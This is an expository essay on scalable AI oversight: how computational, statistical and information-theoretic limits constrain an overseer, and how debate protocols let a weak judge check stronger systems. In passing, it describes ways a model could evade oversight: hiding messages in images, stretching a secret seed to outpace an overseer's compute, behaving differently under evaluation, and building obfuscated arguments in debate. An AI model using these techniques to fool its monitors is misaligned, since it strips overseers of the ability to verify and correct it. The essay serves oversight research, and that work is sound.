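# Which Obstacles to AI Oversight More Compute Removes, and Which It Never Will

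## Three kinds of limit on an overseer

AI oversight means judging whether an AI system or its output is acceptable. The judge, or *overseer*, may be a person, another model or an automatic procedure. Developers use oversight in training, where a model learns from the overseer's verdicts, and at deployment, where they use the verdicts to decide whether a system may run. The difficult case is an AI system more capable than its overseer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

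*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) observes that most work on that question takes the overseer's weakness to be a shortage of computation. Sometimes it is, but an overseer with a vast computer can still lack the evidence it needs. An overseer faces a *computational limit* when its evidence determines the answer but no feasible computation can extract it. It faces a *statistical limit* when evidence of the right kind would determine the answer but it has too few samples, labels or verdicts. It faces an *information-theoretic limit* when the evidence has the same distribution whichever answer is true, so neither more compute nor more of the same evidence helps.

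### One task, three ways to fail

Suppose a developer gives an overseer a model that is equally likely to be type A, which is safe, or type B, which is unsafe. The overseer has to identify the type from observations such as answers, log entries, and flags from automatic checks. These are drawn at random from a distribution P if the model is type A and from a distribution Q if it is type B. The overseer knows P and Q, an assumption that makes the task easier.

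How well can it do with one observation? The answer depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between P and Q, a number from 0 to 1. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. For a finite list of possible observations, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities. The best strategy is to guess whichever type makes the observation more likely. That guess goes wrong only where P and Q overlap, and the overlap has total size 1 − TV. With even odds at the start, the chance of error is half of that, so

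best accuracy on one observation = (1 + TV)/2.

"Best" here means the best of all possible tests, including those that need more computing power than anyone has. *Computationally secure cryptography* (Wichs and Kiffer, 2017) equates this distance with the largest advantage any test can have.

The first case is TV = 0, where P and Q are identical and accuracy is 50%. More independent observations don't help, because a thousand independent draws from P have the same distribution as a thousand from Q. Observations that aren't independent can help. For example, if type A flips a fair coin every day and type B flips once and reports that result every day, the two are indistinguishable on any single day. But their reports over two days have a TV of 0.5, which makes 75% accuracy possible. An overseer who has only looked at single days should therefore not conclude that the two types can't be told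 apart.

With TV = 0.1 the best accuracy on one observation is 55%. More observations help, and how many the overseer needs depends on the shape of the distributions as well as on the TV. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, state the standard rule: the number is of the order of 1/H², where H², the Hellinger divergence, is another measure of the difference between P and Q, and lies between TV² and 2·TV. So a TV of 0.1 means roughly 10 to 100 observations, and simple examples reach both ends:

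- A check never raises a flag on type A and raises one 10% of the time on type B. One flag is proof. Ten observations bring accuracy to about 83%, and 22 bring it to 95%.
- A check raises a flag 45% of the time on type A and 55% of the time on type B. Nothing is ever proof, and the overseer can only count. It takes about 100 observations to get to 84% and about 270 to get to 95%.

The number of observations an overseer needs also depends on the starting odds. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) compares a coin that never lands heads with one that lands heads with a small probability ε. If the second coin is the rare one, about 1/ε flips are enough, because a single head identifies it. If the coin that never lands heads is the rare one, the overseer needs more flips, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of how rare it is. Someone who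 starts out nearly sure that a model misbehaves therefore needs a longer clean record to conclude that it doesn't.

All of these counts assume that nobody tampers with the observations. If each type of model in the 45% and 55% check can shift its own flag rate by five percentage points, both can sit at 50%. The TV then falls to 0 and no number of observations is enough, so the limit is now information-theoretic rather than statistical. Vallinayagam and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of distributions, a test tuned to a slightly lower level of tampering than the true one ends up no better than a coin flip as the data grow.

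The remaining case looks the most favourable in theory. Suppose a type A model prints 256 true coin flips, while a type B model picks a secret 128-bit seed and stretches it to 256 bits with a *pseudorandom generator*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a function whose outputs no fast algorithm can tell from random ones with more than a negligible advantage. Type B can print at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. An overseer with unlimited compute can list them all and check whether the string it observed is on the list. True coin flips produce a listed string with probability at most 2^−128, so the TV is at least 1 − 2^−128 and one observation is almost conclusive.

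Nobody can make the list, though. It has about 3.4 × 10^38 entries, and a machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need some ten trillion years. Every fast test stays near 50%. More printed strings do not help either, because a fast test that worked on many of them could be turned into one that works on a single string. In lecture notes on cryptography, the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly points out that a simple Python program breaks every encryption scheme that protects a 129-bit message with a 128-bit key, but the program has to go through the keys. *Private-Key Encryption* (Vadhan and Rosen, 2006) explains that the usual definition of security in cryptography replaces "no test succeeds" with "no feasible test succeeds". Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom generators exist, and have candidates that have withstood attack, but nobody has proved it.

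### Telling the limits apart

We can find out which limit is stopping an overseer by relaxing the limits one at a time. We first give the overseer unlimited compute. If it still fails, we add unlimited data of the same kind, and if it fails even then, we add a new kind of observation. Whichever addition removes the obstacle identifies the limit.

| What the overseer faces | Accuracy on one observation | With unlimited compute | With unlimited data as well | Limit |
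| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | information-theoretic |
| TV = 0.1 | 55% | 55% | approaches 100% | statistical |
| TV near 1, fast tests at chance | about 50% | near 100% | near 100% | computational |

Statisticians call a fact *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. In the top row of the table, the model's type is not identifiable. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that real safety testing can have the same problem, because if a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, its test behaviour may fit several incompatible accounts of what it is like underneath.

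A new kind of observation does not guarantee successful oversight. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) represents an evaluator by how it sorts inputs into groups it cannot tell apart. The evaluator must give the same verdict on every input in a group, so adding a monitor helps only if it separates some pair of inputs that no existing monitor separates. For example, a second camera with the same view as the first adds nothing. This representation does not specify why the evaluator fails to distinguish two inputs. The reason matters because more compute can fix the problem if the evaluator does too little computation to tell them apart.

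Many papers use "statistical" and "information-theoretic" as synonyms. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) discusses finding a hidden *clique*, a group of points that are all connected to one another, in a network whose other connections are random. In a network of a million points, no method can identify a clique of fewer than about 40. Between about 40 and roughly 1,000, exhaustive search finds the clique but no known fast algorithm does. Above that, fast algorithms work. Wein calls the lower boundary "the statistical or information-theoretic threshold". *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) likewise uses information theory to describe the limits of statistical inference in general.

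That usage makes sense in statistics, where the amount of data is part of the problem's definition and the only remaining question is whether an unlimited reasoner would succeed with it. An overseer can often collect more data, though doing so takes resources. It therefore needs to know whether more samples would help, and using one word for both cases hides the difference. For example, Srivastava's title refers to information-theoretic barriers, but the paper's bound for an evaluator who draws samples at random shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows, so the barrier is statistical in the terms used here. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses yet another classification. Young's informational limit is the impossibility of fully specifying a concept such as "harm", which is a problem with the question put to the overseer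 more than with the evidence.

The clique example also shows that the limits interact. A larger clique is a stronger signal, and a strong enough signal makes an infeasible search take only seconds. So better data sometimes removes a computational obstacle too. Compute therefore comes first in the test, because if unlimited compute alone would have been enough, the evidence already contained the answer.

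### What counts as affordable

Computer scientists classify an algorithm's running time by how its number of steps grows with the size n of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and in *exponential time* if it grows like 2^n. For a list of 100 log entries, comparing every pair takes about 5,000 comparisons, while examining every subset takes about 10^30 steps. With a computer a thousand times faster, an overseer could examine every subset of a list about ten entries longer in the same time.

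The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as whether any two log entries are identical. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example, which Lechner and colleagues use, is whether the variables in a long logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible settings, but anyone given a setting that works can check it by plugging it in. A weak overseer can therefore accept a "yes" from a strong AI system by checking the certificate, without trusting the system. For "no" answers, nobody knows of a certificate that is always short.

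PSPACE, which appears to be larger still, contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A player can force a win if they have a move such that, for every reply, they have a further move, and so on to the end of the game. No short certificate for this is known. P is contained in NP, which is contained in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, though almost everyone in the field believes they do. The early theory of debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, modelled the human judge as able to solve problems in P and the AIs as able to solve problems in PSPACE.

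Lechner and colleagues doubt that this picture correctly describes an AI system's advantage. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If they are right, the overseer's disadvantage is partly a lack of facts, which the classes above do not measure.

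The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Learning theory uses it to measure how many examples are needed to learn a rule. Say an overseer gives each output a risk score and rejects everything above some cutoff. With one output, some cutoff accepts it and another rejects it. With two, no cutoff rejects the lower score and accepts the higher, so the VC dimension is 1. If the overseer instead rejects scores within a range it chooses, two outputs can receive all four combinations of labels, but no range includes the lowest and highest of three scores without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. For a given accuracy, the number of labelled examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution of cases.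 VC dimension describes only the statistical limit, because it doesn't measure computation. Fitting a rule can take a great deal of computation even when it needs few labelled examples.

### Where compute turns into data

An overseer who can generate new observations can turn some statistical limits into computational ones. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of a game and no human play, and reached superhuman strength by playing itself. All of its training data came from computation. An overseer with a working copy of a model can generate data in a similar way. If an auditor has only a fixed log of 10,000 conversations, the log is too small to study a failure that occurs once in a million. With the model and enough compute, the same auditor can run ten million conversations, so the number of samples is now limited by compute.

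Simulation cannot, however, distinguish two types of model that give the overseer evidence with the same distribution. Anything the overseer computes from that evidence also has the same distribution for both types, so the TV remains 0. A simulator adds only what its builders already knew. Running a model ten million times on invented users gives good estimates of how it behaves towards them, but doesn't show whether real users resemble them. So before asking which limit binds, one has to specify what the overseer has: a log, a copy of the model it can query, or the weights.

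A different complication arises when the AI system is an opponent. The thought experiment of giving the overseer unlimited compute holds the AI system's compute fixed, but in practice both tend to grow. In the pseudorandom generator example, each extra bit in the seed doubles the overseer's search and adds almost no work for the model, so a model can cancel out a millionfold increase in the overseer's speed by adding 20 bits. Oversight in such cases depends on the overseer's compute relative to the AI's, and even a large lead may not be enough.

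### A smarter overseer can still fail

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed a problem around 2016 that makes this concrete. The researcher Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, describes a strong agent that oversees a weaker one. The weak agent produces some output, the strong one gives it a score, and the weak agent tries to get the highest score it can. One would expect the stronger party to have no trouble. The examples suggest otherwise:

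- The weak agent solves a Sudoku and hands over part of the solution. The overseer wants partial grids that extend to a complete one. It can solve Sudokus itself, but most of its own solutions do not match the fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment is good. (The puzzle has to be much larger than the newspaper kind for this to bite.)
- The overseer wants pictures of cats with no secret message hidden in the pixels. It cannot tell the clean pictures from the others and has to give them all the same score.
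- The overseer wants strings that result from applying SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, to an input that starts with 111. The function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.
- The overseer wants strings that do *not* come from any short input of that form. The weak agent is supposed to pick a string at random, and the overseer cannot check that it did.

In each of these cases, the weak agent reached its output through reasoning that the overseer never did. For example, the agent might choose an input and then scramble it, which is quick. The overseer sees only the result and would have to work backwards to recover the input.

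The Sudoku and the strings are computational problems, since an overseer with unlimited compute could try every completion of the grid and every short input. Whether the cat pictures are one depends on the secret key. If the key is much shorter than the hidden message, unlimited compute can in principle find the message by trying every key. If the key is random and as long as the message, and the scrambled message replaces pixel noise that was already random, then pictures with and without a message have exactly the same distribution. The TV between them is then 0, so no amount of compute would let the overseer tell them apart.

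A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same text on a site for mathematical explanations, separates the examples by what a short proof can show. For the Sudoku and the strings the overseer wants to see scrambled, a short proof can show that an output is *good*. The proof is the completed grid in the first case and the original input in the second. The overseer can withhold the reward until it gets this proof, so the weak agent has a strong incentive to supply it. For the cat pictures and the random strings, a short proof can only show that an output is *bad*, and the agent would incriminate itself by revealing it. The comment also discusses rewarding the agent for information, but points out that an agent that also chooses the action would then choose actions that generate a lot of information, whether or not they are good.

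Taylor suggests letting the overseer see the weak agent's thought process along with its output. This is a new kind of observation, so it could work even on the cat pictures whose pixels reveal nothing. But the overseer must then understand something of how the weak agent's mind is built, and Taylor would have preferred a solution that assumes less.

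## How debate lets a weak judge check a stronger reasoner

Taylor's suggestion requires the overseer to follow another system's reasoning. In debate, a second AI system points to a place where that reasoning fails, and the overseer only has to judge that place. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly.

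In a debate, two AI systems are given the same question and each states an answer, though they may agree. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, so one side wins only if the other loses. A developer can train both sides by having a model play against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. After training, the developer can use the model's answers without running the debates.

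For example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. A complete case would compare every destination on every point. The debate follows only one line of argument from that case, and stops when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

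### A small debate about prime numbers

One of their examples is a debate about how many primes are in a range, and it works the same way with small numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. The judge can add, and can test one number for primality but not sixteen. Alice must cut each disputed range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then chooses which half to dispute.

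```
0–15: Alice says 7 (true count 6)
├── 0–7: says 4 (true count 4)
└── 8–15: says 3 (true count 2)            Bob disputes this
    ├── 8–11: says 1 (true count 1)
    └── 12–15: says 2 (true count 1)       Bob disputes this
        ├── 12–13: says 1 (true count 1)
        └── 14–15: says 1 (true count 0)   Bob disputes this
            ├── 14: says 0 (true count 0)
            └── 15: says 1 (true count 0)  Bob disputes this
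```

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. Her counts for the two halves must add up to the count she has already given, so if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. If Bob knows the true counts, he can follow the error down to a single number. If Alice had said six and given the true count for every half, no choice would have helped Bob. The judge does four additions and one test here, and would do a hundred additions and one test for the numbers below 2^100.

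The same halving works for any computation with limited memory. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so if it has not stopped after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will run forever. Alice states the result and the program's state at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice gives the state in the middle of that half. They repeat this until, after about m rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. When m is polynomial in the size of the question, so are the number of rounds and the length of each message. A polynomial-time judge who watches optimal play can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE. The judge can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory could work out the result of the whole game by trying the possible debates one after another.

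Irving and colleagues also describe the result in steps. A judge alone can answer the questions in P. If one system may give the judge a certificate, the judge can answer those in NP. If a second system may reply, the judge can settle whether there is a statement that no reply refutes, and each further turn adds another layer of the same kind. With polynomially many turns, the judge can answer the questions in PSPACE. The question of who wins from a position in Hex already has this form, and the two systems can debate it by playing on from that position.

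All this takes little compute for the judge but can take a prohibitive amount for the debaters. Bob has to know the true counts to choose the false half, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes of up to n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Their theorem allows the debaters unlimited compute. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE.

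The paper's one experiment tested a shortage of evidence instead. The judge, a small neural network, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate version, two debaters who saw the whole image each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance; without that rule, the six-pixel result was 74.4%. The debaters could select pixels but couldn't forge them. As the paper points out, debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin is never revealed. Debate can bring out evidence that the judge would have missed, but it can't overcome the information-theoretic limit that remains when neither side can produce evidence that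 depends on the answer.

### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to look at. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge must read from the question and the transcript together, and call the smallest sufficient number the *debate query complexity*. For a question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer, it is at most log₂(s) + 3. The debate goes as follows:

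1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂(s) bits.
3. The judge reads what Alice wrote for the gate and for its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks them against the rule for that type of gate.

For a circuit with 2^40 (about a trillion) gates, Alice has to write about 137 gigabytes. The judge reads 43 bits in total, three of them from what Alice wrote.

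Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply this to the judge's own work. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge would ordinarily read the whole transcript and run a polynomial-time check on it. Instead, Alice writes out that check gate by gate, and Bob points to a faulty gate. If the check has m gates, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits. Since m is at most some power of the question's length n, this is O(log n), or at most a constant times log n. A judge who reads so few bits can only ever look at polynomially many places, so the debate can't decide anything outside PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length that may depend on the question's length but not its content. The questions that need only O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

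The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, and a judge who reads at random and accepts an error rate of a third still needs log₂(n) − 3. For a question of a million bits, the paper says the judge reads around 20 bits, but that is the lower bound. If the judge's check takes n³ gates, the method above requires reading about 63 bits, which is still very little. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem does.

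### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater may have the advantage when debaters have limited compute, as real ones do. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for such *obfuscated arguments* and thought the problem might seriously limit debate and related methods.

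The standard example uses factoring. Take a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test tells both debaters that x is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. As an argument, Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten statements is false. To say which, Bob would have to factor x, and for large enough numbers nobody has published a feasible way to do that. Whichever interval Bob disputes, Alice divides it into ten again. If x has 600 digits this takes about 600 rounds, and a Bob who guesses has practically no chance of arriving at a factor. (In this case the judge could simply run the fast test. The example stands for questions where the judge has no such shortcut.)

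The judge learns little from Bob's failure to find the flaw, because Bob would also have found none in a true argument of the same size. The judge can't accept every argument in which Bob finds no flaw without accepting lies, or reject them all without also rejecting long honest arguments.

The limit here is the honest debater's compute, not the judge's. With unlimited compute, Bob would factor x and go straight to the false interval. Giving both sides a larger budget does not solve the problem, because Alice can pick a longer number with almost no extra compute, just as a model can lengthen the seed of its pseudorandom generator.

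### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument as T steps, each of which a person could check given the earlier steps it relies on. Bob names a wrong step, and the judge asks a human about only that step. Bob can find it by going through the steps and predicting what a human would say about each. The honest side needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, even if the liar has unlimited compute. The number of questions to humans doesn't grow with T. If a model has drafted a very long contract, a lawyer would have to judge only the disputed passage.

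This version of the protocol uses *cross-examination*, in which a debater or the judge can question a copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the exchange. The copy therefore cannot adapt its answer to what the original has said. If the debater is a language model, the judge creates the copy by deleting the earlier messages from the model's context.

People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also treats human judgment as random. In its example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice leaves out a study and predicts that a human would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters and compares the share who see the flaw with Alice's figure. But an error too small for this comparison to detect could recur at each of the T steps and add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that shifting each human probability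 by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, for some modest K. The number of human answers then grows with K², and the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. The constants are also large, so even for K = 1 the protocol as written requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The paper makes no attempt to reduce this number, and a machine-checked version of the proof has different constants, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how many ratings a practical version would need.

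The more serious problem is T, because somebody has to produce the complete argument in steps that people can check. An AI system may reach its answer by a much shorter route, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of training data, and the version for people might then be too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that some computations may have no human-checkable version of polynomial length. This repair also loses the appeal of the original game, which was that the debaters spelled out only the part of the argument they disagreed about.

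### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol in which Alice can leave things out again. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*, and a debate runs like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how probable it is that the subclaims are true, singly and in combination.
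3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim and the process repeats. After d levels, a human judges the claim that is left.

The score at each level depends on the difference between Bob's earlier probability for the current claim and the probability implied by the new estimates for its subclaims. If the difference is in the direction Alice predicted, Alice gains and Bob loses in proportion to its size. If it is in the other direction, Alice takes a loss. At the last level, the human's answer replaces the new estimates. The stakes rise with each level so that an honest Alice who catches Bob only at a late level still gains overall.

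Suppose Alice obfuscates, so that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is most likely true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice obfuscates again at the next level, Bob can spread the 10% chance that it is false over ten new subclaims and will usually be off by about one point. Alice earns very little, because she can't tell Bob's estimates from the truth any better than Bob can find the flaw.

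The difficulty arises when Alice is honest and Bob is dishonest. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs all ten. Bob can again claim that one of them is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. He is now completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice again earns little. The estimates that defeat an obfuscated lie therefore also defeat a true argument that depends on all of its subclaims.

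The protocol therefore promises a win only to honest arguments that are *stable*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define an argument as ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. (An earlier version used a different definition, which caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed it, and joined the paper.) If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Now take the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is only 4. The theorem has two parts:

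- If Alice can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, honesty secures Alice a certain minimum reward, whatever Bob does.
- If Alice lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps Alice's average reward lower, whether or not the argument is stable.

If no stable argument exists, then, the debate may fail to support a true answer, but lying still doesn't pay.

The paper describes Bob's compute as comparable to Alice's, which is generous unless the number of subclaims, q, is very small. In the theorem, Bob is a circuit of size on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question, d is the depth of the argument and η is the extra reward that a lying Alice may still get. Each gate of this circuit can run Alice's whole model once. The factor q·2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims, about 160,000 for five and over 10 billion for ten. For honesty to be Alice's best policy, η must also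 be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), which makes Bob larger still when the argument is deep. However, the compute Bob needs does not explode with the difficulty of the subclaims, as it does with obfuscated arguments.

The proof constructs this Bob by starting with one who gives every combination of answers the same probability. As long as some test based on Alice's model can tell Bob's estimates from the truth on average, the proof shifts the estimates to defeat that test. After a limited number of shifts no such test is left, which is why the final circuit has limited size. But each shift requires the correct answers, which take exponential time to compute, so the paper states that the procedure cannot be run. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find one. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says the exponential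 step is likely unavoidable. It asks for a proof of this, or for natural assumptions that would make the step unnecessary.

### Does the theorem settle the worry about obfuscation?

Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem with Christiano in 2020, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes argued that it was always possible to keep liars from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to tell honest arguments of that kind from dishonest ones, and Barnes said the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked whether the result wasn't significant news for people who had thought obfuscation let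 liars win.

Under the theorem, whether a liar can win depends on whether the true answer has a stable argument, and Barnes seems right that the theorem leaves open how many true answers do. A mathematical proof is an unstable argument because one false step ruins it. Barnes also mentions a system that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations, and may translate a sentence correctly without having a compact argument for its meaning. AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may first have to spell out what a vague question means, and a mistake there invalidates everything after it.

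Brown-Cohen and Irving point to questions with many independent pieces of evidence. They showed that stable arguments exist for such questions under the earlier definition of stability. But the judge has to know that the pieces are independent, and an AI system could offer twenty findings that look separate but all come from the same source.

Barnes's reply includes two more hopeful possibilities, both unresolved. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most false claims, in which case the problem would seldom come up. Or someone may find a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would notice which part was wrong.

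In the same discussion, Irving added the condition that Bob must have access to what Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, she may be able to steer the argument in ways that Bob can't counter. So a developer can't use an older, trusted model as Bob and expect the guarantee to hold.

### Sampling instead of estimating

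A later and simpler protocol replaces Bob's estimates with random sampling. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims, Bob demonstrates this and Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each, and the debate continues there. After d levels, a human judges the remaining subclaim.

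Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that requires a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false as well, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of them. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single false statement would be enough, and Bob's chance falls to one in 50. The measure of sensitivity that Li and colleagues use, known as *fractional block sensitivity*, turns out to be the same quantity as ρ in the prover-estimator paper. Bob's chance of staying on the track of a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level, and at least 1/ρ^d over the whole debate. With five levels, the differences are large:

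| What Alice says about 99 subclaims | ρ | Guaranteed chance of exposing a lie in one debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66 are true and a majority is needed | about 4 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 are true and a majority is needed | 50 | about 1 in 300 million |
| all 99 are true and all are needed | 99 | about 1 in 9.5 billion |

In the top row, about 4,700 repetitions expose a lie with 99% probability, while the full tree has about 9.5 billion subclaims at its lowest level.

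The protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are better. They hold for each question, not only on average. Each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's strategy had to be fitted to a particular Alice. Finding Bob's strategy doesn't take exponential compute, because it is a calculation from the structure of the argument.

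Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if the parties can learn about human judgment only by asking questions and every question at the bottom of the tree is different. Any method then needs on the order of ρ^d questions. They call their protocol *instance-optimal* because this holds for each particular argument, not just the worst one. The count includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks very little but Bob has to work through every step. For an unstable argument, then, more compute helps only by letting the debaters search longer.

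A related result suggests that the need for stability isn't specific to debate. A single untrusted system can prove to a weak judge that it carried out a fully specified computation correctly. The known proofs of this fail when some steps depend on human judgment, because nobody can write code for that judgment, and this is why debate uses a second system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, want to remove the second system because debate assumes that both sides are equally able and that one of them tells the truth. They succeed for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If the result survives errors in 1% of the answers, the judge needs on the order of 100 spot checks. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation that relies on outside judgments. When the result depends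 on every answer, the judge would have to check them all.

### The human answers at the bottom

Every one of these debates ends with a question that somebody answers correctly. The theorems call the source of the answers an *oracle*, and each takes it as given in some form:

- In the 2018 theorem the judge is a fixed algorithm, and its verdict on the last statement counts as the truth.
- In the result on reading costs, the judge reads every bit correctly and never misapplies the rule for a gate.
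- Doubly-efficient debate lets raters disagree, but treats the share of them who say yes as the correct probability. If three-quarters of raters share the same mistake, the protocol confirms the mistake.
- In prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues, the human's answer at the lowest level is the standard for everything above it.
- The proofs of Chen and colleagues tolerate wrong answers to a small fraction of the questions, but not a bias that affects many of them.

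The debaters must also predict the oracle's answers, usually with high accuracy. More compute may help them do this, but it does not improve the oracle's answers. If people would give the same answer to a base question whether the correct answer was yes or no, the debate only replaces one question the judge cannot answer with another. What a model can learn from a judge who makes mistakes is a separate mathematical problem.

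## What a human judge's verdicts can teach a model

The debate theorems assume that both debaters can predict how the judge would rule, but a model at the start of training can't. It has to infer the judge's standard from which past answers the judge accepted. Lechner and colleagues work out how much a model can learn from these verdicts, and how far a few wrong ones can set it back.

In this setup, questions arrive one at a time. Alice answers yes or no, she and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge rules yes or no. The debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer. They know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. For each possible judge, the correct answer is defined as the one Alice can defend before that judge whatever Bob replies. A *mistake* is a round in which Alice proposes the incorrect answer.

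A verdict can mislead the debaters even if the judge applies the standard perfectly, because the verdict depends on how well they argue. The judge may reject a right answer that Alice defended badly, or accept a wrong one that Bob failed to attack. So Alice can win a round without learning whether the answer was right.

### The debate learning dimension

The *debate learning dimension* of a set of judges measures how many mistakes the debaters may have to make before they know enough. In the game that defines it, an adversary picks the questions and verdicts to keep the debaters ignorant for as long as possible. At least one judge in the set must agree with all the verdicts so far. When the questions stop, several judges may still be possible, and Alice's past answers may contain more mistakes under some of them than under others. The adversary's score is the highest of these counts, and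 the dimension is the highest score the adversary can force, whatever the debaters do.

Lechner and colleagues prove that this dimension is the best possible limit on mistakes for debaters who follow a fixed strategy and work together to learn the answers. If the dimension is 100, some sequence of questions will lead them to make 100 mistakes, and with the best strategy they never make more.

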